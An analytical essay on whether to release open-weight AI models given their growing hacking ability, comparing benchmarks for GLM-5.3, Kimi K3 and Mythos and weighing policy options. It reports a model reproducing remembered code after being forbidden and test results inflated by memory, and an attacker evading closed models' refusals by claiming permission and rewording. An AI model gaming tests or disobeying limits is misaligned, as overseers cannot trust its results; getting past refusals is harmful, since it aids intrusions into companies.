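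A country that has a model's weights can keep using that model, but it may not get the next one. Ukraine chose Google's open-weight model Gemma as the basis for its national language model, and its acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, gave sovereignty as the reason in a foreword to a Tony Blair Institute report. Google cannot take Gemma back, but it could stop publishing new versions. Relying on Chinese suppliers carries the same risk. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported in July that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open-weight models. Because defenders need better models as attackers get them, a country that cannot train its own still depends on foreign companies' willingness to publish.

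Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* doubts that the letter would disperse much power. Customers would have more models to choose from, but a few companies would still own the most powerful systems and the infrastructure behind them.

### Innovation and liberty

The Cato Institute commentator considers restriction the greater danger partly because of its effect on competition. Open models are often cheaper and easier to adapt, so people can try things that would be too expensive or not allowed on a closed service. They also make it harder for a government to interfere with access to information. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that US rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems at home and leave other countries to lead in open models.

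Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* bases the liberty argument on ownership. Users can own an open-weight model, whereas a company lets customers use a closed one temporarily and on the company's terms. The post is neutral about release, however, and lists hacking and terrorism among the possible harms of release.

These arguments lead some people to put the burden of proof on anyone who wants a restriction. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* proposes that regulators permit powerful open models by default. They would restrict a model only if it posed an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure could reduce and the evidence met a minimum level of confidence. When considering whether to delay a release for testing, they would give little weight to speculative estimates of harm and full weight to the benefits lost. Supporters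 of caution reply that firm evidence may emerge only after release.

Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's hacking skill comes largely from its general skill at programming. If the same is true of other models, a regulator who restricted only the models best at hacking, in order to keep most of the benefits of open release, would also restrict the open-weight models most useful for writing ordinary software.

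### The precedents: security tools and encryption

Security professionals have argued about publishing attack tools for decades. In 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a program that scanned networks for known weaknesses, and critics warned that intruders would use it. Metasploit, which H. D. Moore released in 2003, went further by supplying exploits that a user could select and run. Both penetration testers and criminals now use Metasploit routinely.

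A more recent case is Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency made public in March 2019. It turns compiled programs back into something resembling source code. randomchaos' *March 2019 changed who reads binaries* argues that defenders gained more than attackers from its release, because attackers already had commercial tools, sometimes pirated ones. This argument about marginal risk applies to an AI model only if attackers already have something as good.

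Open-weight models resemble free security tools such as Metasploit and Ghidra in that both attackers and defenders can use them, and the publisher cannot take them back. Free tools also help defenders who could not afford commercial ones. But Metasploit and Ghidra require more skill from the user. Most exploits in Metasploit target flaws that are already public, and the user has to choose a suitable one and work out why it failed. Ghidra's output is of little use to someone who cannot read code. A capable AI model can read the code, write an exploit, test it and try again, work that used to require an expert. It can do the same for a small hospital that has no security expert, but the hospital must then fix the flaws the model finds, while an attacker needs only one that works.

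The other precedent is the fight over encryption in the 1990s. US law treated strong encryption software as a munition, and companies needed a licence to export it. After Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, copies soon spread abroad, and federal prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. His supporters later printed the source code as a book, which they could export legally, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. Meanwhile, US companies sold foreign customers software with deliberately weakened encryption. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000, but much software still supported the weak encryption. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using it.

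Supporters of open weights can draw on much of the history of US export controls on encryption software. The controls did not stop determined people from copying software across borders, foreign developers supplied what US companies could not, and ordinary users were left less secure. Foreign AI models are already available.

But encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. Criminals can use it to hide their messages, and ransomware gangs use it to lock their victims' files, but the gangs need another way to get into the network first. A model that builds exploits can provide one. Encryption was also much easier to reproduce. A competent programmer could write a working version from a published description, whereas few companies can afford to train a leading AI model. Governments therefore have far fewer producers to deal with than in the 1990s, although many of those that publish weights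 are in China, where a US rule on release would not bind them.

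## Positions between a ban and unrestricted release

Many people in this dispute support neither a ban nor release without conditions. Some think attackers will get models that are good at hacking regardless, so governments should stop restricting these models and focus on defence instead. Others want developers to release such models in stages, with tests at each level of capability and early access for defenders.

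### Saxe's argument for wide access

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, has argued at length against restriction. He worked as a contractor for US military and intelligence agencies, then spent four years at Meta, where he founded the team that tests models' hacking abilities. According to ChinaTalk, he recently co-founded Abundant Security, which may give him a stake in how much organisations spend on AI for defence.

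In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (1 July 2026), Saxe argued that attackers already have powerful AI for hacking, because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones and an attacker can remove their refusals and train them further for hacking. Serious attackers are also unlikely to rely on closed models, whose providers employ teams to detect and block abuse. Saxe's argument implies that restricting a closed model takes little away from these attackers, while defenders lose a tool they were willing to use under supervision.

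He also thinks defenders have more to gain from AI than attackers do. They outnumber attackers, own far more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. A skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation without AI, whereas defenders are losing and have a strong reason to adopt something new. He adds that criminals have had AI for several years that can write deceptive messages, and it hasn't completely changed how they work.

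Saxe concludes that developers should make strong hacking models widely available as closed services, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He also wants US companies to publish the weights of more capable models, mainly because he fears dependence on China. He asks readers to imagine that 80% of the AI work in democracies runs on models under Beijing's indirect control, and that those models execute commands on everyone's servers. He grants that stronger American open-weight models would also help attackers. He considers the Chinese supply chain a much greater danger, though he doesn't estimate the size of either risk.

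This part of his case is strongest for an American model that is no better at hacking than the Chinese models already available, because releasing it would give buyers an alternative with almost no added risk. A model well ahead of the Chinese ones would give attackers capabilities they don't already have. SecureWorld's *Alert* attributes a similar argument to the security researcher Niels Provos and to Saif Khan, who helped design US export controls. They say that restricting American models alone does not slow the spread of the capability and leaves China to supply the world's open models.

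Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts part of the reasoning into mathematics. Suppose a developer withholds a model and some group finds an adequate substitute at a rate of λ per year, so that its average wait is 1/λ years. If the model is worth q to that group, releasing it immediately raises the group's expected capability t years later by

q × e^(−λt).

If expert attackers find substitutes for a model faster than defenders do, and the model is equally useful to both, releasing it helps defenders more, as Saxe would expect. But an unskilled criminal with no other source gains almost the full benefit of the model from its release. Saxe's point that attackers have alternatives therefore applies much more to governments and professional gangs than to opportunists.

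### Why Saxe calls GLM-5.2 an emergency

Saxe sounded much more alarmed in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, published about a week after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Before the release, he wrote, attackers who wanted the best AI agents had to keep opening fake accounts and tricking the model into helping. Even if they succeeded, the AI company had logs that could later expose their methods and targets. He believes this risk helped limit attackers' use of agents over the previous nine months.

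GLM-5.2 removed that risk because it can carry out long tasks on its own and runs on eight Nvidia H200 chips, which an attacker could keep in a warehouse. Saxe expects a black market in hosted models that don't refuse requests, like the existing markets for malware and stolen passwords.

Saxe's alarm is consistent with his call for wider access, because he thinks the US government restricted the wrong model. It cut off access to Mythos, which runs on servers that staff monitor for misuse around the clock, when anyone could already download GLM-5.2, a capable agent that can't be monitored. Since the release of GLM-5.2 can't be undone, he sees helping defenders adopt AI faster as the remaining option. He accepts that this will sometimes give attackers access to the closed models too.

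Saxe's evidence about actual harm is harder to reconcile with the alarm. In the July post he wrote that "the sky is not falling", citing reports from AI companies and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that AI has mostly improved existing methods of attack. But by his own account, monitoring was holding attackers back during the period those reports cover, so they are weak evidence about what happens afterwards. He told ChinaTalk that no part of the US government tracks all the signs of how adversaries use AI, and he is helping to set up an organisation that would.

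### Uren and the Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, jointly warned that they expect AI to transform both attack and defence within months (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). They told business leaders to disconnect systems that need not be online, install patches faster, deal with unsupported software, tighten logins and permissions, and practise responding to a breach. They also urged defenders to use AI.

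Four days later, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep these capabilities from malicious users. The statement does not mention open-weight models or limits on access, so this is his inference. An official who thought restrictions could still delay malicious users by a few months would have given businesses the same advice.

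Uren's evidence comes from an investigation by OALABS Research into a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two closed models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The man, who apparently lived in Addis Ababa, carelessly edited his CV on the server he was attacking from. He told the models he had permission and often gave them only vague instructions, and they looked for weaknesses, wrote exploits and collected data. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request.

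Uren thinks the same man could now manage with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model he could run himself. Uren wants governments to prepare for a world where everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk, and to spend less effort on export bans and mandatory safeguards.

The attacker in this case used monitored services for over a thousand sessions, which gives some reason to doubt Saxe's claim that attackers avoid them. A more careful criminal might have stayed away. But if careless attackers keep using closed services, restricting the strongest closed models keeps those models' abilities from them, at least until an open-weight model catches up. The case also suggests that the wide access Saxe proposes would need better monitoring than these two models had.

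### Defenders who adopt slowly

Saxe himself says the outcome depends on who adopts AI, how, and how fast. Defenders' greater numbers and computing power help only if organisations use them, and there is good reason to doubt most will do so quickly. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* warns that if defenders keep working at human speed, attackers will find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

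Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions* agrees with Saxe that the US government should help defenders instead of restricting models, but its figures show how hard this would be. By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, and 75 had been fixed. Some of the reports were only weeks old, but several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up. The median time to resolve a flaw on the US government's list of known exploited flaws had also risen, from 32 days to 43.

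Hospitals, water utilities and ports are likely to adopt AI security tools even more slowly. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, note that they often run old systems and compete with banks for scarce security staff. Until now, the shortage of skilled attackers has given them some protection. To use an AI agent, they need someone to supervise it and make sure it does not interrupt treatment or the water supply. Security companies have little incentive to build products for these small, varied customers, so Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to choose the most critical organisations, fund tools that suit them and send engineers to install the tools. One US programme is already investing more than $40 million in automated patching for hospitals.

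Before AI could help, organisations already knew how to fix many of the problems Saxe wants defenders to address, such as administration pages exposed to the internet, logins protected only by a password, and software with known flaws. A better model can find these problems sooner and write some of the fixes, but someone still has to approve the changes and pay for them. Saxe acknowledges part of this difficulty when he writes that security companies do not yet sell products that make full use of the models.

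### Release in tiers

Supporters of staged release want to use restrictions to gain time. In July 2025, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed a system of tiers in *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). The proposal would allow open release for most models. If a model crossed a defined safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved researchers. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not give them the weights. If no form of open release was safe, the developer would keep the weights private.

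The proposal leaves the thresholds to government AI safety institutes and outside experts, so it sets no limit on how good at building exploits a model could be before it moved to a stricter tier. Limiting downloads to credentialed researchers would also exclude many defenders, such as the volunteer who maintains a widely used program. A single leak by an approved user would make the weights public.

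Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel use OpenAI's gpt-oss to show why they want common standards. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they write that OpenAI delayed the model in July 2025 and retrained it to perform malicious tasks, to see how dangerous someone else could make it. The company decided it was no more dangerous than existing models and published the weights. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. The researchers also object to using existing models as the standard, because that standard shifts with every release.

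AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* lists measures that a developer could combine at different stages. AISI's technical staff consider it especially important to filter harmful material out of the training data and to run audits in which testers get full access to the weights. Full access lets testers measure the worst that a retrained model can do. A developer could repeat such an audit before each wider release.

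The list also includes checking users' identities and releasing a model in stages while monitoring its use. Staged release is most informative while the developer still hosts the model. If a published model proves harmful, the developer can stop offering downloads and replace it with a safer version, which at least slows the harmful version's spread. The last option is not to publish the weights. AISI says none of these measures guarantees safety.

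### How long a head start must last

Neither the think tank's proposal nor AISI's list specifically calls for defenders to get a model first. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, make that case with a game between a defender and an attacker. For each flaw, the defender must find it, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The attacker needs only to find the flaw and build an exploit, or can work backwards from the patch once it is out. The AI each side has determines its chance of completing most of these steps in a given round. A successful exploit does damage of

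d × (1 − c),

where d is the harm if no machine has the patch and c is the share of machines that do.

In this game, giving both sides a better model at the same time does not help the defender and can make things worse, because the attacker has fewer steps to complete. Withholding the model leaves both sides with the previous generation. Giving it to the defender first produces the best result. Mozilla had this kind of advantage when it used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox before the model's public release.

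The result depends on the attacker staying a generation behind throughout the head start. Landolt and colleagues also estimated each side's abilities using a panel of language models instead of measuring real attackers and defenders.

Commey allows for attackers who find a substitute during the head start. Suppose defenders put protection in place at a rate of μ per year, attackers find a substitute at a rate of λ, and public release follows after τ years. The chance that a typical defender is protected before either event is

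μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The table applies this formula to two of Commey's examples. In the favourable one, defenders need about 5 months on average and attackers about 13. In the unfavourable one, defenders need two years and attackers three months.

| Head start | Chance of protection in time, favourable case | Chance of protection in time, unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 9% | 2% |
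| 30 days | 18% | 3% |
| 90 days | 42% | 7% |
| One year | 70% | 11% |

These rates are only illustrative, but they show that a delay like Z.ai's two weeks with GLM-5.3 may achieve little by itself. In the unfavourable case, even an unlimited head start would protect only one defender in nine. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail by four to seven months, which suggests that attackers may find substitutes sooner than the favourable case assumes.

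Commey also compares whole policies, counting both the benefits of release and the harm from opportunistic misuse. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, immediate release with safeguards came out best in 44%, a head start followed by release in 31%, permanently controlled access in 18%, and release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares changed considerably when Commey widened or narrowed the range of assumptions, so they are not the odds that each policy is right.

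### An authority over every developer

A head start also ends early if another developer publishes a comparable model. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes a US standards body to test leading models. It would resemble FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers under federal oversight and is funded by the industry. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a leading model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Aspen Digital notes that the June executive order already set up a voluntary review of the same length.

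Hassabis says the rules could cover open and foreign models, though they would not stop Z.ai from posting its weights. He hopes the US body would lead to shared international standards. Saxe thinks stopping the spread would take more cooperation than the US and China have managed on Taiwan, Iran or climate change. Özcan and colleagues want the world's AI safety institutes to coordinate their tests, but acknowledge that these have different priorities and mandates.

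An agreement among the few companies near the frontier could work without every government taking part, but it would last only as long as all of those companies kept to it. A developer with a long lead can give defenders useful time on its own, as Anthropic tried to do with Mythos Preview, but a developer whose model only matches what is already public gives them almost none by waiting.

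## How close open-weight models come to the best closed models at hacking

The gap between open-weight models and the best closed models depends on the skill and the closed model being compared. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits in Anthropic's tests, but open-weight models do worse in longer attacks on simulated networks. The best closed models have also improved since April.

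The gap was wide a year earlier. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models in 2025 and found the largest differences in software engineering and hacking, where the best US model solved 20 to 80% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns*.

### Measuring the gap in months

AISI measured the capability lag in July 2026 with 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and attacks on websites. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight would normally need a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt.

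GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months. In its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

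AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or fails to keep a long plan going.

CAISI reached a similar answer for GLM-5.2 by combining many tests into one score. It borrowed a method from educational testing, where examiners compare students who have answered questions of different difficulty. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

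1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, then puts the abilities on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model solves half the tasks at a given difficulty, a model 400 points stronger should solve about 91% of them. GLM-5.2 scored level with Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On 17 September CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3, which it called the most capable open-weight model at hacking that it had examined. It again estimated that the model was about four months behind the best US models, according to the IlSoftware.it article *Anthropic*.

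The formula treats hacking as a single skill. If a model is excellent at finding flaws but mediocre at exploiting them, its score will be in between, and the lag calculated from that score may describe neither skill well. The score can also be based on little data. For Kimi K3, the government testers had results from only one test.

A four-month lag also doesn't mean that open-weight models will match today's best closed model in four months. In June, GLM-5.2 was four months behind because it resembled a model from February, but Mythos Preview was already far ahead of both. AISI warned that it could not predict from its measurement whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

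In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gave Anthropic's prediction that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. In an early test of that prediction, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on at least one measure of exploit building after about three months.

### Turning known flaws into exploits

Most of the evidence on exploit building comes from *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), the test based on Chrome's V8 engine. It uses 41 flaws reported since the start of 2024 and keeps V8's usual defences switched on. Google pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws, which gives some idea of the difficulty. The model has 300 turns, each with one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. Software checks the results using random values that the model cannot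 guess.

The test's 16 markers fall into five tiers. The first two markers require the model to run the faulty code, and the next three require it to show that it has triggered the flaw, for instance by crashing the program. Four more cover reading and altering memory inside the V8 sandbox, a walled-off area meant to contain the damage from such flaws. The next five require access to memory outside the sandbox. The last two require the model to take over the program's execution and run code of its choice.

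Lee and Brumley tested eight publicly available models. Most could routinely reach the faulty code and crash the program, but under the standard conditions only GPT-5.5 took control of the program's execution, and only for one flaw. Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code for 18 of the 41 flaws.

CAISI ran the same test on GLM-5.2, which reached 21.4% of all markers, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 was well below Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at building exploits, although Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had described it as rivalling them at agentic work. It also solved 39% of CAISI's capture-the-flag challenges (hacking puzzles where the goal is to find a hidden string), compared with 48% for Opus 4.8 and 71% for GPT-5.5.

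AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, shortly before the planned release of its weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* ranks it above GLM-5.2 but far below the newest closed models. Across 41 flaws, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice, while the leading US models did so for 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the scores to one decimal place.

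Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks later with an ExploitBench score of 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek. In September, Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 on the same test and counted 50 full exploits in 410 attempts, or about 12%.

| Model | Who ran ExploitBench | Share of markers reached | Full exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 21.4% | |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI and CAISI | 24.4% | None |
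| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | 32.2% | None |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 54.4% | |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | | 50 of 410 attempts |
| Mythos Preview | CAISI | 57.2% | |
| Mythos Preview | Lee and Brumley | | 18 of 41 flaws |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Leading US models, July | UK AISI and CAISI | 76.2% | 20 of 41 flaws |
| Mythos 5 | Z.ai | 78.0% | |

Z.ai's 54.4% and Anthropic's 12% are compatible because Anthropic counted only complete exploits, while Z.ai almost certainly gave credit for every marker reached. If 54.4% were a rate of complete exploits, GLM-5.3 would have beaten the leading US models, which managed 20 of 41 (49%). Z.ai's figure for Mythos 5 is also close to the share of markers that the government testers reported for the leading US models (76.2%).

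Partial credit makes middling scores hard to interpret. Running the faulty code and triggering the flaw account for five of the 16 markers, so a model that did both every time and never got further would score about 31%. Kimi K3 scored 32% without completing a single exploit. The gap between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which scored 54%, matters more than the gap between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, because somewhere between 32% and 54% a model starts producing exploits that an attacker could use.

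### Whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview

Anthropic's 410 attempts were probably ten at each of the 41 flaws. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50, or 12.2%, and Mythos Preview in 56, or 13.7%. If the attempts were independent and the two models equally good, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.129 × 0.871 × (1/410 + 1/410)) ≈ 0.023,

where 0.129 is the success rate of the two models combined. The observed difference is 1.5 percentage points, and chance alone would produce one at least that large more than half the time.

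The test does not prove that the models are equally good either. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 3-point lead for GLM-5.3 to a 6-point lead for Mythos Preview. With a 6-point lead, Mythos Preview would succeed about 1.5 times as often as GLM-5.3. Attempts at the same flaw also tend to succeed or fail together, so how the models would compare on other flaws is probably more uncertain than this interval suggests.

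Mythos Preview's 13.7% is lower than the 44% (18 of 41 flaws) that Lee and Brumley reported, but they gave it three attempts at each flaw and counted the best one. Under that rule, a model that succeeds in 13.7% of its attempts would solve about 15 of 41 flaws of equal difficulty.

Anthropic also used a harder internal test, in which a model has to take full control of a program's execution. GLM-5.3 succeeded in four of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Mythos Preview succeeded in six, according to Tom's Hardware, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded in none. Kumari adds that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 also failed every task. The difference between four successes and six is very weak evidence that one model is better. The difference between four and none is also weak evidence, because if two equally good models had four successes between them, one model would have all four about one time in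 eight.

Mythos Preview has a clearer lead on the ExploitGym test, which contains 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and gives the model an input that triggers each flaw. The *ExploitGym* paper reports 157 working exploits (17.5%) for Mythos Preview and 120 (13.4%) for GPT-5.5. Cheng and colleagues report only 15 for Opus 4.6. According to IlSoftware.it, GLM-5.3 scored 9.4% when CAISI ran the test in September, a little over half of Mythos Preview's rate. The comparison is rough, since the earlier runs had a two-hour limit and some defences switched off, and CAISI may have used other settings. Still, ExploitGym covers far more kinds of software than ExploitBench, so GLM-5.3's near-parity on V8 may not extend to other targets.

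GLM-5.3 was a very rapid improvement on its predecessor, which came out two months earlier and produced no full exploits in the government's V8 tests. Z.ai says in GLM-5.3's model card that the model's hacking ability developed faster than expected during the later stages of training.

### Finding flaws

By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models at an earlier stage of an attack. It scored 84.5% on the CyberGym test, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, eWeek reported. On ExploitBench, it trailed Mythos 5 by 24 points. Z.ai acknowledges the difference, and KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that the company considers the model better at finding and verifying flaws than at the deeper stages of exploitation.

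CyberGym is an imperfect measure of how well models find flaws, though. It consists of 1,507 known flaws in 188 software projects, and the model's main task is to write an input that reproduces one of them. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that this is different from discovering a flaw that nobody has reported. Someone searching for new flaws also has to sort through crashes. When CyberGym's developers looked for new flaws, they got 759 crashes, and manual checking showed that only nine were zero-days.

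The scores are also getting close to the maximum, where a test stops separating good models from better ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes this problem in early comparisons of GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview. The two models looked similar at first, but harder tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed a large gap in exploit building. GLM-5.3 tied with Mythos 5 on CyberGym, but harder tests may show a similar gap between them.

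Test results can also reflect a model's memory of the code. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security, planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model recalled from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that recalls the original code can use it to spot what has changed. In some runs the recalled code gave GLM-5.3 an early clue, and in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular had forbidden it.

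Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so memory doesn't necessarily give GLM-5.3 an advantage over them. But because models can remember public code, results on it may overstate how well any model would do on private code it has never seen. One remedy is to test models on flaws that became public after the models' training data ends. Cheng and colleagues did this with 12 flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, but their published results cover only Anthropic's models.

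There is better evidence that GLM-5.3 can find new flaws when experts work with it. In one session with Anthropic's researchers, it found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a visitor's computer. It also helped the researchers find exploitable flaws in wireless and graphics drivers. These results are a more worrying sign of what a skilled attacker could do than a benchmark score, because nobody had supplied a patch or a description of the flaws. But they don't show how much the model could help less skilled users.

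### Attacking a whole network

Open-weight models have done worse at long attacks. In AISI's 32-step simulation, each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking in its time. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the closed models GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 nearly completed the simulation.

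Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the attack on average, while the leading US models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks without human help if someone gives it initial access. One success in ten attempts shows that it can complete the attack, but its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

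Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model has to choose its own route and recover from failures. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it used its access to one application to reach internal services, set up new connections between machines, and wrote and repaired its own tools for extracting data.

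Closed models did much better. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another result of 12 out of 12. The scenarios differed, so the numbers can't be compared directly, but the difference in difficulty would have to be very large to explain the whole gap between the open-weight model's three of 13 and GPT-6 Astra's nine of ten.

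These results are consistent with the near-parity with Mythos Preview on V8. GPT-6 Astra is a newer model, so Irregular's comparison measures the gap to the current leaders, while Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April. The tasks also differ. A model that builds an exploit works on one program and can try again after a mistake, while an attack on a network requires a long sequence of steps. Small differences in reliability at each step can therefore produce large differences in how many attacks are completed. A model that gets through each of 32 steps 95% of the time would complete all of them in about one attempt in five.

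### What a run costs

Open-weight models are much cheaper to run than the closed models they match. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared pairs of models on short tasks that both always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

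A lower price lets an attacker make more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. Repeated attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds. A model that completes an attack one time in ten has an 88% chance of completing it at least once in 20 attempts. But V4-Pro got less far than Sonnet 4.5, and if it can't get past a particular step, all 70 attempts will fail, at a total cost of $85.

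The price of tokens doesn't include human work. In Anthropic's $20.40 experiment with GLM-5.3-Flash, the model worked for eight hours and needed only 20 minutes of a person's attention, but that person was an Anthropic researcher who knew which two flaws to supply.

Attackers who want privacy also have to pay for hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form that uses one byte per weight, so its roughly 700 billion weights take up about 700 gigabytes of memory, and the model needs more while running. GLM-5.3 has the same base model. The setup Saxe described, eight Nvidia H200 chips, has about 1,100 gigabytes of memory in total. A criminal group could afford that, but most people working alone at home could not.

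### What the tests leave out

AISI's simulated network has no active defenders, which probably inflates every model's results but may inflate those of the less reliable models most. In a monitored network, a failed attempt can alert the defenders and end the attack, so an attacker can't count on making 20 attempts. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker often gets only one chance to use an exploit. They describe a case in which Mythos Preview built an exploit that worked almost every time, while publicly known exploits for the same flaw were unreliable. ExploitBench doesn't measure this kind of reliability, because a model can submit any number of versions within its 300 turns and keeps credit for every marker it reaches.

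A full exploit on ExploitBench is also only part of an attack on a real computer. Cheng and colleagues compare it to taking control of a single browser tab. An attacker would usually need another flaw to reach the rest of the machine.

Other omissions may make open-weight models look weaker than they are. A model's results depend on its harness, the software that gives it tools, returns their output and tracks its progress. In Lee and Brumley's test, GPT-5.5 completed an exploit with OpenAI's own programming tool that it had left unfinished with the standard harness. Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* compared open-weight models with Opus at finding flaws in spring 2026. The open-weight models trailed on the harder programs, but a good harness closed most of the gap, and GLM-5.1 matched Opus throughout.

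Attackers can also use more than one model. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* found that V4 Pro alone did not clearly improve on the best open-weight results in a set of simulated break-ins, but that combining it with GLM-5.1 did. Standard evaluations test one model at a time. AISI also says its results probably slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

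Extra training could make a bigger difference. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on exploitation tests, although both were made from the same base model. Z.ai attributes all the improvement to further training. Anyone with the weights can continue that training, although few groups have Z.ai's computing power and expertise. CAISI and AISI tested models as their developers released them, so their scores don't include any gains from further training by others.

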